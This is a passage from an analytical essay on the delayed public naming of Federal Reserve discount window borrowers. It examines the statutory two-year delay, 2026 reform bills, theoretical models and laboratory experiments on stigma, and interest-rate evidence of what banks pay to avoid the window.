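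Bernanke's reasoning gives a test for the length of the delay but no number. His remark about annual reports comes closest to one, since most firms would publish at least one within about a year. Later official accounts describe the compromise but don't explain the length of the delay. In its summary of the Act, the Federal Reserve describes the changes as "designed to promote transparency" while protecting its independence and the usefulness of its lending. Its general counsel, Scott Alvarez, and his counterpart at the New York Fed, Thomas Baxter, testified to Congress about lending disclosures in June 2011, almost a year after the periods became law. The statute gives no reason for choosing eight quarters.

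Justifying the length of these delays would require evidence of how quickly news of a loan goes stale. A 90-day discount window loan made on 10 March 2023 was due back in early June, almost 22 months before the Board had to name the borrower. If repayment makes a name harmless, a one-year delay would have worked nearly as well as a two-year one. Yet a Bank Term Funding Program borrower could be named on the day its loan fell due. It is hard to see how both periods follow from Bernanke's test.

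Congress may have counted the delay from the end of the facility for emergency loans, but from the date of the loan for the discount window, because emergency facilities close once the crisis has passed and the discount window stays open. Naming an emergency facility's borrowers a year after it closes cannot frighten anyone away from it, whereas each release of discount window names reaches banks that may need to borrow the following week. This does not show that either delay is the right length, and the two years look more like a political settlement than the result of measurement.

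### The borrowers named every month in 2020

In April 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would drop the delay for some of its pandemic lending. It would publish each borrower's name, loan amount and interest rate at least every 30 days for the facilities backed by the CARES Act, that spring's main relief law. These facilities bought company bonds and lent to mid-sized businesses, states, cities, and investors in bonds backed by consumer and business loans. The Fed kept the usual one-year rule for the facilities that supported securities dealers, money market funds and issuers of short-term company debt.

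The law already allowed this. The Chair can release names early if he finds that doing so would serve the public and not harm the facility. The names in the reports to Congress are confidential only if he requests it.

Public money was one reason for the difference. Congress had given the Treasury funds to absorb losses on these facilities, so taxpayers would bear the first losses. The kind of borrower probably mattered as much. The facility for states and cities lent to only two borrowers, the State of Illinois and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority. Both sell bonds to the public and publish their accounts, so investors already knew they were short of money. Neither has depositors who can withdraw their money in an afternoon. By contrast, a securities dealer that borrows overnight from other firms can lose its funding almost as fast as a bank can.

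The episode shows that the Federal Reserve does not consider delay necessary for every emergency loan. It is weaker evidence that naming borrowers promptly is harmless, because the Federal Reserve chose to name those who had the least to fear from it. We also cannot tell from the published lists how many eligible firms stayed away to avoid being named.

### Proposals in 2026

The bank failures of 2023 renewed Congress's interest in the discount window, mostly in how it operates and its reputation. *Bringing the Discount Window into the 21st Century Act* (2026, H.R. 3390) passed the House on 9 February and went to the Senate's banking committee two days later. It would require the Board to review the window within 240 days, including its technology, opening hours and security, and ways to reduce the stigma of using it. The Board would then write a plan to fix any problems it found and report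 to Congress, with a confidential annex for anything that might endanger a bank.

The bill would keep the two-year delay. Even if the Board's review concluded that eventual naming adds to stigma, the Board could not change the date without further legislation. In the House debate, the bill's supporters blamed a more immediate fear (Congressional Record, 2026). French Hill, who chairs the House's financial services committee, said that worry about the market's reaction, along with outdated technology, had delayed use of the window in 2023. A list due in 2025 could not have moved the market in March 2023. If banks feared an immediate reaction, they must have expected the news to get out some other way.

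In a March 2026 speech, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks avoid the discount window because of the stigma that "disclosure and higher borrowing costs present". But the disclosure she described was the weekly publication of lending totals, which has almost no delay.

At the same event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed changing the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. According to the ABA Banking Journal, he wanted banks to be able to count what they could borrow at the discount window towards that requirement, up to a cap. He suggested that regulators might base each bank's cap on how much it had used the window. Healthy banks would then have a reason to borrow in quiet times, which should reduce stigma however soon borrowers' names were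 published.

Saphir (2026), in *Fed's discount window supports market liquidity, Jefferson says*, reports that an online portal now handles 60 per cent of discount window loans, which banks once had to arrange by telephone. Banks can also pledge Treasury securities late in the day and borrow against them the same day. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said on 22 September that he believed such changes reduce the frictions that may make healthy banks hesitate to borrow. The changes do not affect when the public learns of a loan.

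Only one of these proposals would put the delay under review. The U.S. Senate's *Discount Window Preparedness Act* (2026), which Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced on 20 May, would give the Board 270 days to examine its weekly balance sheet report and look for ways to discourage speculation about who has borrowed. The Board would have to consider "the effects of disclosure requirements described in section 11(s)" of the Federal Reserve Act, which is the two-year rule, and could then recommend changes in the law to Congress. Because the stated purpose is to reduce speculation, the review seems more likely to produce a case for a longer delay or fewer details than for naming borrowers sooner. The summary in Office of Sen. John Kennedy's *Kennedy, Warner introduce bipartisan legislation to modernize the Federal Reserve Discount Window* (2026) lists four changes but omits this review.

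The main provision of the U.S. Senate bill would require banks with more than $100 billion in assets to take a test loan at least every quarter, and those with $10 billion or more at least twice a year. All of the largest banks would then appear in every quarterly release, so a bank's presence there would not necessarily mean it had needed the money. Readers might still pick out the real loans if the tests were always small, so the bill would let regulators vary the size, length and timing of the tests where that would reduce stigma. Economists have used laboratory experiments to study whether compulsory borrowing hides the banks in trouble.

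The bill would have the Board consider in its review whether breaking down the weekly figures by district helps speculators threaten individual banks. But an older law, in the same section of the U.S. Code that keeps a borrower's name confidential for two years, requires the Board to publish the assets and liabilities of each of the twelve Reserve Banks every week. The Board would again have to ask Congress to change the law before it could stop publishing the breakdown.

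## Economic models and laboratory tests of secrecy and delay

Whether a two-year delay is justified depends on how banks and their creditors behave when a loan may become known. Economists have studied this with mathematical models and laboratory games in which paid participants act as banks and investors. Both start with a single bank short of cash that must decide where to borrow.

### When the discount window is worth the risk

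In a strained market, private lenders may charge a bank more than the discount window would. The bank can save money at the window, but its creditors may find out. It gains by using the window only if

interest saved > chance of being identified × loss if identified.

Suppose a bank needs $1 billion overnight and private lenders charge 44 basis points more than the discount window. In *Discount Window Stigma During the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Ghysels, Sarkar and colleagues (2015) found that banks were willing to pay roughly this premium. It would come to $4.4 million over a year, or about $12,200 for one night. Suppose also that the bank expects to lose $10 million if its creditors learn that it borrowed from the window, because some will withdraw and others will demand higher rates. The bank will then pay the premium if it thinks the chance of exposure is above about 0.12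 per cent, or one in 800.

An overnight loan saves so little that a bank can avoid the window without being especially nervous. A 30-day loan on the same terms would save about $367,000, and the bank could accept a risk of up to 3.7 per cent, provided the longer loan was no easier to notice.

The premium measures only the product of the chance of a loss and its size. A bank that pays $12,200 may fear a 0.12 per cent chance of losing $10 million, or a 12 per cent chance of losing $100,000. The difference matters for disclosure because a run would be a large loss, but the danger mostly passes once the bank has recovered, so a delay removes most of it. A smaller loss of reputation might last for years, in which case a law that makes publication certain could cost the bank more than the risk of a leak.

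Even the product is only a lower bound on stigma. *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) defines a bank's stigma as the highest spread it would pay over the primary credit rate, the rate the window charges sound banks, to avoid borrowing there. Researchers see only the spread the bank actually paid. A bank that paid 44 basis points might have paid 200 if private lenders had charged that much.

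### What a delay takes away and what it leaves

Under delayed disclosure, a borrowing bank's expected loss has two parts. Creditors may discover the loan early, while the bank is still in danger, and they will see the bank's name when the central bank publishes it. Most banks have recovered or failed by then, so publication mainly harms those that are still fragile or have become fragile again.

The table continues the example, with a saving of $12,200 and a loss of $10 million if creditors find out early. A 2 per cent chance that the bank is fragile two years later, with a loss of $200,000 if it is, adds $4,000 to the expected cost. All these figures are illustrative.

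| Disclosure rule | Chance of early discovery | Expected loss from early discovery | Expected loss from later publication | Does the bank borrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 100% | $10,000,000 | None | No |
| Never publish | 0.05% | $5,000 | None | Yes |
| Publish after two years | 0.05% | $5,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Never publish | 0.15% | $15,000 | None | No |
| Publish after two years | 0.15% | $15,000 | $4,000 | No |

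On these numbers, delay works nearly as well as permanent secrecy. It cuts the expected loss from $10 million to $9,000, and the bank borrows. But if the chance of early discovery rises to 0.15 per cent, the bank does not borrow under either delay or permanent secrecy, and Congress could not change that by lengthening the delay.

The result is also sensitive to the loss on publication day. If that loss were $1 million instead of $200,000, later publication would cost the bank $20,000 on average, which alone would deter it from borrowing. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar note that some observers think stigma has grown since the 2008 crisis, partly because the law now ends borrowers' anonymity after two years. By this arithmetic, those observers could be right even if old news does very little harm.

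A bank that would otherwise lose $13 million in a forced sale should still borrow from the window, even if immediate naming costs it $10 million. Naming therefore mostly deters banks that need the loan less, which reinforces stigma.

Fear of exposure can also do damage long before a crisis. The Dallas Fed distinguishes stigma in the moment, when a bank that needs money holds back from borrowing, from anticipatory stigma, when a bank that never expects to borrow makes no preparations. It thinks anticipatory stigma explains more of the recent trouble. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank tried to borrow in March 2023 but were too poorly prepared to get enough money quickly. A delay helps with this only if it persuades banks, in quiet times, that they might one day use the discount window.

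### Weak borrowers and adverse selection

The example so far has assumed a number for the creditors' reaction. Economists derive that reaction from adverse selection, which arises when lenders cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones and set a price that drives the safe ones away.

Suppose ten banks each want to borrow $100. Eight are sure to repay, and the other two each have an even chance of repaying nothing. Lenders who cannot tell them apart expect to get back 90% of what they are owed, so they must ask for about $111 in repayment. The sound banks' investments would return only $108 each, so those banks turn the loans down and the eight good investments never happen. Lenders are left with the two weak banks and must ask each for $200.

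The central bank can help by lending to the two weak banks on terms that attract them but not the others. If private lenders can see which banks borrowed from the central bank, they can offer loans to the other eight at close to $100. The central bank takes on the risk that the weak banks will not repay.

*Understanding Discount Window Stigma* (Ennis and Price, 2020) describes a model that Huberto Ennis, an economist at the Richmond Fed, published in 2019. In it, each bank knows how likely it is to repay, the market does not, and everyone can see who borrows from the discount window. Window borrowers are riskier than average, so they pay more for their other borrowing in the market. Some banks therefore accept a market rate above the window's rate to avoid being taken for weak. An earlier model by Ennis and John Weinberg (2013) showed that this behaviour is rational only if the market is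 right to think window borrowers are less healthy. If creditors were merely prejudiced, another lender could profit by lending to the banks they shunned.

In Ennis's model, stigma is a sign that the window is helping. The window draws weaker banks out of the private market, so rates there fall and more sound banks can borrow and invest. The model also explains why a bank might borrow from the window before it needs to: it then has less to raise later in a market that charges heavily for risk. Ennis and Price suggest this as one reason banks took loans from the Term Auction Facility without an obvious immediate need.

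This is a problem for the case for secrecy, because creditors who can see who borrowed are not making a mistake that secrecy would correct. If they could not see it, they would have to charge sound and weak banks more similar rates. Ennis assumed that everyone sees every loan, but only to keep the mathematics simple, and a lower chance of discovery would have given similar results. So the model gives little reason to think that a delay would end stigma if creditors still had some chance of finding out who borrowed.

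### How secrecy can stop a run

*Fighting Crises with Secrecy* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2020) gives the strongest theoretical argument for hiding borrowers' names. In its model, secrecy lets the central bank rescue the whole banking system by lending to only some banks, whereas publishing the names makes every bank borrow. This differs from the usual argument for secrecy, which is that banks will not borrow if their names come out.

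*Fighting Crises* (2016), the working paper behind the article, assumes that each bank has a risky project to finance and an older asset, such as a bundle of mortgages, that backs its deposits. The asset is either good or worthless, and nobody can tell which without paying to examine it. In this model, a run means that depositors pay to examine the asset and withdraw if it is worthless, regardless of what other depositors do. In an interview with the American Economic Association for *Quietly preventing a bank run* (2020), Ordoñez said that this view of runs suits modern finance, in which large institutions lend to banks against particular collateral.

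A depositor gains from an examination only if the asset is bad and the project would also have failed, since otherwise the bank repays anyway. Depositors therefore leave the bank alone as long as

(1 − q) × (1 − p) × K < γ,

where q is the chance that the project succeeds, p the chance that the asset is good, K the money in the project and γ the cost of an examination.

Suppose the project uses $100 of deposits and fails one time in ten, and an examination costs $1.30. In normal times, 10 per cent of assets are bad. The gain from an examination is 10 per cent of 10 per cent of $100, which is $1.00, so depositors don't examine any banks. Then house prices fall and 25 per cent of assets are bad on average, ranging from 15 per cent at the best banks to 35 per cent at the worst. The average gain is now $2.50. Depositors examine every bank, and a quarter of the banks lose their funding.

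The central bank now offers to exchange these assets for government bonds at a discount. Banks know more about their own assets than depositors do, and the offer appeals most to the banks with the worst assets. Suppose the weaker half accept, and 20 per cent of assets at the other half are bad. If the names are secret, a depositor who pays to examine a bank has an even chance of finding perfectly safe bonds. The expected gain from an examination falls to 10 per cent of 50 per cent of 20 per cent of $100, or $1.00, so depositors stop examining banks, and the secrecy also protects the half that never borrowed.

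If the central bank publishes the borrowers' names, depositors don't examine those banks, because the banks hold bonds, and examine the others instead. Examining one of the others is worth $2.00, and would be worth $1.50 even at the best bank, so every bank has to borrow to avoid a run. Publication also stops the crisis in this model, but the central bank has to take on the assets of all the banks instead of half of them. It recovers less than private owners would from the assets of failed banks, and taxpayers cover the shortfall.

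According to Ennis and Price, officials asked nine of the largest American financial firms in 2008 to take capital from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the Treasury's bank rescue fund, so that smaller firms would feel less stigma in accepting it. Che, Choe and Rhee (2024) have modelled stigma in such rescues, and Hu and Zhang (2025) have modelled how last-resort lending could be designed to overcome it.

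In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, secrecy depends on the banks' cooperation, and stigma gives them a reason to cooperate. A bank that holds government bonds would like to tell its depositors, but doing so would reveal that it is weak, because only weaker banks took the bonds. Its weakness will last into the next period, when depositors could use the information against it, so it keeps quiet. In the usual account, secrecy is a way to avoid stigma so that banks will borrow, whereas Ordoñez told the Association that "secrecy is the end, not the means, of lending facilities."

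### Where secrecy fails

The central bank controls the number of borrowers through the haircut it takes on their assets. If the haircut is tiny, every bank takes part and secrecy saves nothing. As the haircut rises, the better banks drop out. The best policy is the largest haircut that causes no runs. Beyond that point, depositors begin to examine banks again. If the haircut is very large, no bank borrows, and the crisis goes on as if the facility did not exist.

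Secrecy can therefore make creditors suspect every bank. If only the weakest fifth of banks in the example had borrowed, 23 per cent of the assets at the others would be bad, and examining an unnamed bank would be worth $1.84. Depositors would examine all of them, including those that already held government bonds. Gorton and Ordoñez find that publication does better than secrecy over part of this range. This is a serious practical weakness, because a central bank has to set the haircut in the middle of a crisis without knowing the quantities in the formula.

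Another objection is that secrecy weakens discipline. When depositors examine a bank, bad assets come to light and money can move to better uses. Dang, Gorton and colleagues (2014), in *Banks as Secret Keepers*, argue that banks have to hide information about their loans so that deposits keep a steady value, but accept that this conflicts with producing the information that directs money to good investments. Ordoñez also granted, in the same interview, that banks might take riskier bets, and politicians might press for looser use of public money, if they knew nobody would ever find out. He would rather curb those temptations directly than publish names. A delay is one way to curb them, because the loans eventually become public, but too late for a bank's creditors to act on the information.

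Gorton and Ordoñez find some support in history. In Victorian England, a country bank short of money could go to a discount house, a dealer in short-term debt, which might in turn borrow from the Bank of England. The public did not learn which bank had needed the money, and Gorton and Ordoñez think this is why Bagehot's advice to lend freely worked. Before the Federal Reserve existed, private clearing houses in the United States also hid the names of banks that borrowed in panics. These examples show that lenders have long valued secrecy, but they include no similar panic with published names for comparison.

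### Adding a delay to the model

Creditors in Ennis's model see a loan at once, and Gorton and Ordoñez compare immediate publication with permanent secrecy. Neither paper models a delay like the one in the American rule, but a small extension of the numerical example gives some idea of its effect.

Suppose the central bank keeps the names secret during the crisis and publishes them when normal times return. The delay still prevents depositors from examining banks during the crisis. By the time the names are published, 10 per cent of assets are bad on average. The borrowers were the weaker half of the banks, and if they are still as far below average as before, 15 per cent of their assets are bad. Examining a named bank is then worth $1.50 and costs $1.30, so depositors examine the named banks even though the crisis is over.

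If half of the borrowers' disadvantage has disappeared by then, 12.5 per cent of their assets are bad. An examination is then worth $1.25, and depositors do not examine them. The right delay therefore depends on how long a borrower's weakness lasts. This may be much longer than the loan, because a bank can repay even if its mortgages are no better than before.

Banks would also foresee the publication. If they expected it to hurt them, fewer would borrow at a given haircut, and the central bank would have to offer better terms to keep enough of them in the scheme. Delayed disclosure would then cost taxpayers more than permanent secrecy, but still less than immediate naming.

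### A laboratory version of the bank's choice

Stigma is hard to isolate in market data because a bank that stays away from the discount window may not need money. Olivier Armantier, then at the New York Fed, and Charles Holt of the University of Virginia therefore built a game in which they controlled who needed money and who could see the loans. They reported their first results in *Overcoming Discount Window Stigma* (2020) and the details of a second series of experiments in *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?* (2024).

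In the second series, each session had twelve participants at Chapman University, six as banks and six as investors. They kept their roles for 30 rounds and met a new partner at random in each round. Sessions lasted about 70 minutes, and participants earned roughly $26 on average, plus $7 for turning up.

At the start of a round, the computer makes each bank solvent with cash to spare (a 1 in 2 chance), solvent but short of cash (1 in 6), or insolvent and short of cash (1 in 3). Every bank earns 50 points. A bank short of cash must either sell assets or borrow from the central bank. If it sells assets, it loses 40 points and nobody sees the sale. If it borrows, it loses 20 points and its investor may discover the loan. The investor then decides whether to fund the bank. A funded bank earns another 50 points. The investor gets 100 points for funding a solvent bank, nothing for funding an insolvent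 one, and 50 for declining.

An investor who sees a loan knows that the bank was short of cash, and only one in three such banks is solvent. Funding one earns 33 points on average, while declining earns 50. Funding a bank with no visible loan earns at least 67 on average. Investors should therefore decline to fund banks with visible loans, even though some of them are solvent.

A bank saves 20 points by borrowing and loses 50 if its investor sees the loan and declines, so it should borrow only if the chance of discovery is below 40 per cent. Armantier and Holt made that chance fall as more banks borrowed, because each borrower was then harder to pick out.

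| Number of banks borrowing | Chance that the investor sees the loan | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 37.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 50% | 25 | 20 |
| 3 or more | 25% | 12.5 | 20 |

In an average round, three banks are short of cash. If all three borrow, each does better than it would by not borrowing, but if none does, a bank that borrowed alone would be worse off. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no bank can do better by changing only its own choice. The banks can be stuck in the bad equilibrium, where none borrows, even though they all know the good one exists.

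Participants drifted towards the bad outcome. In the random borrowing experiment, the share of banks short of cash that chose to borrow fell from about 55 per cent in the first three rounds to 22 per cent in rounds 13 to 15. In the 2020 experiments, neither making the loans cheaper nor making them harder to detect reduced stigma significantly. The result on detection is the most relevant to disclosure, and it is evidence against the idea that better concealment alone will persuade banks to borrow.

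### Compulsory borrowing

Another policy did work in 2020. In each round, every bank had a one-in-six chance of having to borrow, whether or not it needed cash, and investors could not tell these loans from voluntary ones. If nobody volunteers, the only visible borrowers are banks picked at random, and two-thirds of those are solvent, so investors should fund them. A bank short of cash then has no reason to stay away, so the bad equilibrium cannot last. By the end, more than 75 per cent of banks short of cash were borrowing voluntarily.

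Armantier and Holt ran a harder test in their 2024 paper. Participants first played 15 rounds under the original rules, and by the end most banks avoided the central bank. Armantier and Holt then introduced a remedy. The table gives the share of banks short of cash that chose to borrow.

| Remedy from round 16 | Rounds 13–15 | Rounds 16–18 | Rounds 28–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-six chance of a compulsory loan | 22% | 32% | 44% |
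| One-in-three chance of a compulsory loan | 25% | 31% | 57% |
| Free loans | 19% | 36% | 63% |

All three remedies helped, but none raised borrowing to the 100 per cent that theory predicted. When loans were free of the 20-point charge, a bank saved 40 points by borrowing, more than the 37.5 it could expect to lose even as the only borrower. It should therefore have borrowed whatever the others did, but more than a third of banks still refused at the end. Borrowing was still rising when the session stopped, so a longer session might have eliminated the refusals.

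To find the reason, Armantier and Holt examined what participants did after each outcome. A bank was about 25 percentage points less likely to borrow in the next round if its investor had seen its loan, but only about 9 points more likely if the investor had not. Whether the investor then funded the bank made no significant difference, so participants seem to have disliked discovery itself.

Banks also learned less from good experiences once they had settled into avoiding the central bank. In the 2020 experiment, a compulsory loan that went unnoticed made a bank about 35 percentage points more likely to borrow voluntarily in the next round. In the 2024 experiment, the effect was 12 to 15 points. The habit of borrowing lasted too. When Armantier and Holt removed compulsory borrowing after 20 successful rounds, banks kept borrowing for the remaining ten. Armantier and Holt (2023), in *Discount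 Window Stigma with Random Borrowing*, also report that the habit survived sudden shocks to banks' cash or solvency, which is when a central bank would need them to borrow.

Compulsory loans therefore seem better at preventing stigma than at curing it. That is a bad sign for the Senate bill on compulsory test loans, because banks have avoided the existing window for decades. Armantier and Holt suggest random borrowing at the newer Standing Repo Facility, which the Federal Reserve opened in 2021 to lend overnight against Treasury and agency securities. The abstract of the published version of *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?* also concludes that adding a new facility can help.

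Test loans could still be worth requiring for practical reasons. Before they failed, Silicon Valley Bank had not tested its access to the discount window for more than a year, and Signature Bank had not for more than five years. Signature also had no collateral there.

### From the laboratory to a real bank

Armantier and Holt call their work a partial step towards understanding stigma, though they cite evidence that the effects of such experiments generally carry over to professionals. I trust the direction of their results more than the sizes. A participant who made a bad choice lost a few points and began the next round with a new bank, whereas a real bank can fail and the person who decides can lose their career. Armantier and Holt report a joke among bankers that a discount window loan brings a call from the regulator to ask if everything is all right and another from the boss to fire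 them.

A visible loan is also probably worse news about a bank in the game than in reality. In the game, two-thirds of the banks that need cash are insolvent, and the central bank lends to them without checking, whereas the Federal Reserve asks for collateral and offers primary credit only to sound banks. On the other hand, each bank in the game has only one investor, so no run can build up among depositors. Real compulsory loans may also be easier to recognise than those in the game, where every loan is the same size.

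No treatment tested delayed disclosure. Investors learned of a loan in the same round or never, and the computer gave every bank a new condition each round. To test the American rule, experimenters would have to let a bank's condition carry over between rounds and publish each borrower's name several rounds after the loan. They could then vary the delay to see how long it had to be before banks stopped minding disclosure. Participants disliked being discovered even when it cost them no funding, which suggests that some would still mind after the news had lost its financial importance.

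## What banks pay to avoid the discount window

In the laboratory, Armantier and Holt knew which banks needed cash. Economists who study real banks usually don't, so they look at interest rates. Suppose a bank borrows privately at 5.63 per cent on a day when the discount window charges 5.50 per cent. It pays 13 basis points more than it has to. If the two loans are otherwise alike, the bank must dislike the window enough to pay the difference.

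### Reading stigma from an interest rate

Armantier and colleagues call this premium realised stigma, and treat it as a lower bound on the bank's reluctance to use the window. A very reluctant bank may pay no premium, because in ordinary times it can borrow privately for less than the window charges. The premium can also rise while the bank's reluctance stays the same, if lenders start charging it more because it looks weak.

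The volume of window lending is a worse measure of avoidance, because both can rise at once. Suppose one bank will use the window as soon as private rates exceed the window's rate, while another will wait until they exceed it by 10 basis points. If private rates rise to 5 basis points above the window's rate, the first bank borrows from the window and the second pays the extra 5 basis points to borrow privately.

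Economists can infer stigma from a premium only if the private loan resembles the discount window loan in length, collateral and other terms. The bank must also have enough unused collateral at its Reserve Bank and a working arrangement for borrowing against it. Otherwise it may have paid extra because it had no choice, as Silicon Valley Bank, which was unprepared, might have done in March 2023. The premium should also be large enough in dollars to matter to the bank. On $100 million borrowed overnight, 13 basis points comes to about $360, which a bank might pay to avoid an unfamiliar procedure or to keep a regular lender happy.

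### The auctions of 2007 and 2008

The Term Auction Facility came close to meeting these conditions. The Federal Reserve opened it in December 2007 because banks were avoiding the discount window. Both facilities lent to the same banks against the same collateral, with the same haircuts, and the Federal Reserve did not disclose borrowers' names at either. The window generally had better terms where the two differed. For example, a window borrower could repay early and refinance if interest rates fell.

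*Discount Window Stigma During the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, by Olivier Armantier and three co-authors, studies the bids of 185 banks in 21 auctions of 28-day loans held between 17 December 2007 and 22 September 2008. The Federal Reserve accepted the highest bids first until it had allotted all the money on offer, and every winner paid the lowest accepted rate.

A bank that saw no stigma in borrowing from the discount window had no reason to bid above the window's rate at auction. For example, if the window charged 2.25 per cent and the auction settled at 2.50 per cent, a bank that bid 2.60 per cent would win and pay 25 basis points more than the window's rate. If it had bid 2.20 per cent, it would have lost the auction, but it could have borrowed the same sum from the window at 2.25 per cent on the day the auction money arrived.

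Yet 56 per cent of bidders in the average auction bid above the window's rate. These bids were probably not mistakes, because half of the banks that ever made one did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered, and 38 banks did so every time. The banks also risked having to pay more than the window's rate, since most auctions after mid-March 2008 settled above it.

The average premium in these high bids was 44 basis points. The economists found similar premiums in two private markets where banks or their affiliates borrowed against collateral. The premium was 42 basis points in the market for short-term debt backed by bundles of loans, and 46 in the repo market, where a borrower sells securities and agrees to buy them back.

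After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the premium rose to 143 basis points in the auction and 117 in each of the two markets, an average of 126. The auction figure comes from a single auction, but it was held while people were guessing which firm would fail next. At 143 basis points, a bank borrowing $1 billion for 28 days was offering to pay about $1.1 million more than it would have paid at the discount window.

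Even so, 118 of the 185 bidders also borrowed from the window at least once, usually overnight. If they had borrowed the same amounts through the auction for 28 days, they would have paid $2.21 in interest for every $1 they paid at the window. They were apparently willing to risk being discovered when the saving was large enough, as the inequality in the previous section predicts.

Banks outside New York, whose loans were easier to pick out of the weekly district figures, were more likely to bid above the discount window's rate to avoid borrowing from it. Foreign banks were almost twice as likely to do so as American ones. The number of other banks that had used the window the week before made no detectable difference, which fits poorly with the idea that banks will borrow more readily when other borrowers make them harder to identify.

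### Federal funds trades from 2014 to 2024

The auctions ended in 2010. To measure stigma since then, Armantier, Marco Cipriani and Asani Sarkar studied the federal funds market, where banks borrow money held at the Federal Reserve, overnight and without collateral. Earlier researchers had to infer individual trades from payment records. Armantier and colleagues used reports of each trade and its rate, which all but the smallest banks have had to send to the Federal Reserve since April 2014. The table, from their March 2026 revision, gives the share of federal funds that banks borrowed at rates above the discount window's. Small banks here are those with less than $50 billion in assets, though domestic banks with less than $5 billion do not have to report.

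| Period | Small domestic banks | All domestic banks | All banks, including foreign | Average premium, all banks (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 to 10 March 2020 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.5 |
| 16 and 17 September 2019 | 13.1% | 6.6% | 9.7% | 42.6 |
| 11 to 31 March 2020 | 43.1% | 38.0% | 28.1% | 6.0 |
| April 2020 to June 2022 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 15.2 |
| July 2022 to 8 March 2023 | 27.2% | 14.6% | 2.1% | 10.0 |
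| 9 March to 31 May 2023 | 34.8% | 12.0% | 1.7% | 21.7 |
| June 2023 to 1 July 2024 | 48.6% | 19.0% | 1.6% | 12.9 |

In September 2019, cash suddenly became scarce in the repo market. Over two days, banks borrowed about $5 billion a day in the federal funds market at rates above the discount window's, while the window had only one borrower a day on average.

Six months later, at the start of the pandemic, the Federal Reserve cut the window's rate to 0.25 per cent. The eight largest American banks then announced that they were borrowing there, to encourage other banks to do the same. Three days after the announcement, domestic banks still bought 83 per cent of their federal funds at rates above the window's. But the premiums that month were small, averaging 6 basis points.

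The third episode began in July 2022, eight months before Silicon Valley Bank failed. It had not faded much a year after First Republic Bank, a large Californian lender, failed on 1 May 2023. In the year after that failure, small domestic banks paid an average of 13 basis points above the window's rate on 48.6 per cent of their federal funds, according to a table by Armantier and colleagues, although they write "more than half".

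A change in the window's rate may explain part of the contrast with earlier years. The Federal Reserve added a penalty to the rate until March 2020, when it suspended the penalty. A bank paying 30 basis points more than its rivals for federal funds might have paid less than the old window rate but would have paid more than the new one. Something similar may have happened in March 2008, when the Federal Reserve halved the penalty and the share of high auction bids jumped. Figures from before and after such a change are therefore hard to compare, but the change doesn't explain why a bank would pay more than the window charged.

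Armantier and colleagues estimate that small banks paid nearly $500 million in extra interest in the last period, which looks far too high. The premium of thirteen basis points is an annual rate, so on the reported average of $1.3 billion borrowed overnight, it costs about $4,700 a night, or less than $2 million over the thirteen months. Charging a full year's premium on each night's loan would give about $460 million over about 270 working days, so the calculation seems to have left out the length of the loans. The formula for the 2008 auctions also leaves it out. Adjusting for the 28-day length of those loans reduces the reported extra cost per auction from $172 million to about $13 million.

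The correction weakens the evidence from 2023 and 2024, because banks that together pay $4,700 a night may be paying for convenience. Convenience is a less plausible explanation for the premiums of September 2008 and September 2019.

### Weak banks and premiums

Between 2014 and 2024, 2.4 per cent of banks that had paid a premium failed, compared with 0.7 per cent of all banks in the sample. The overall rate is a poor benchmark because the sample must contain about 7,000 banks, given that 49 failures make up 0.7 per cent of it, and most of those banks are too small to report federal funds trades and so cannot show a premium. Armantier and colleagues give a fairer comparison in a footnote, which reports no failures among banks that bought federal funds but never paid more than the window's rate. Premium payers still failed more often in this comparison, although the number that failed must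 be very small.

The link does not show that avoiding the window caused the failures. Lenders charge weak banks more, so a bank may pay a premium because it is already weak.

Banks that borrowed from the window failed at a rate of 0.4 per cent, lower than the rate for the average bank. This is hard to reconcile with adverse selection models, in which creditors avoid window borrowers because those banks really are weaker. Armantier and colleagues suggest that habit may sustain the stigma instead, as it seemed to in laboratory experiments.

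Test loans may also have lowered the figure. In a survey of bankers reported by Huther, more than 80 per cent had used the window in the past year, and over 70 per cent said their last loan was a test. Armantier and colleagues excluded only test loans below $1 million, so healthy banks that took larger ones still count as borrowers. Over the whole decade, then, a creditor who learned only that a bank had used the window had no good reason to withdraw money. The same news could mean much more in a crisis. First Republic owed $63.5 billion in discount window loans a few weeks before it failed.

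### Scott's objections

The legal scholar Hal Scott doubts that this research establishes much. In *Stigma and the Discount Window* (2026), he attributes the federal funds result to "a narrow subset of idiosyncratic transactions". He is right that the subset is narrow. Foreign banks buy most federal funds, and outside the crises of 2019 and 2020 they almost never paid more than the window's rate, so the share for all banks in the last period was only 1.6 per cent.

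The trades look less idiosyncratic when counted by bank. Of the banks that bought federal funds between July 2022 and July 2024, 54 per cent paid more than the window's rate at least once. Half of those banks did so in at least about two-thirds of their trades. Banks that do this so often presumably have a reason, though it need not be stigma.

One such reason, Scott suggests, is that a window loan requires collateral and a federal funds loan does not, so a bank might pay extra to keep its assets free. Armantier and colleagues tested this by looking at the collateral banks had already placed at the window. On average, a bank that paid a premium between 9 March and 31 May 2023 could have borrowed 76 per cent of the money from the window that same day against that collateral. For the banks with available data, the figure was 98 per cent in September 2019 and 83 per cent in March 2020. Much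 of the collateral at the window consists of business and consumer loans that private lenders seldom accept, so a bank gives up little by using it.

This is a good answer for the crises, since it also shows that most of these banks had working access. It is less complete for the calmer year that followed, because the collateral figures stop at the end of May 2023. Even if nobody could ever find out about the loan, a bank might also avoid the window to keep its borrowing capacity untouched in case a run began the next morning.

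Armantier and colleagues also looked at other overnight markets, including two in which borrowers provide collateral. These were repo lending against Treasury securities and lending by the Federal Home Loan Bank of Pittsburgh, one of a group of government-sponsored lenders that serve member banks. Rates in both sometimes exceeded the window's, although less often than in the unsecured markets. Scott's point about collateral does not apply to these two markets, but the data are market rates rather than the choices of particular banks. Some repo borrowers are securities dealers, which cannot use the window.

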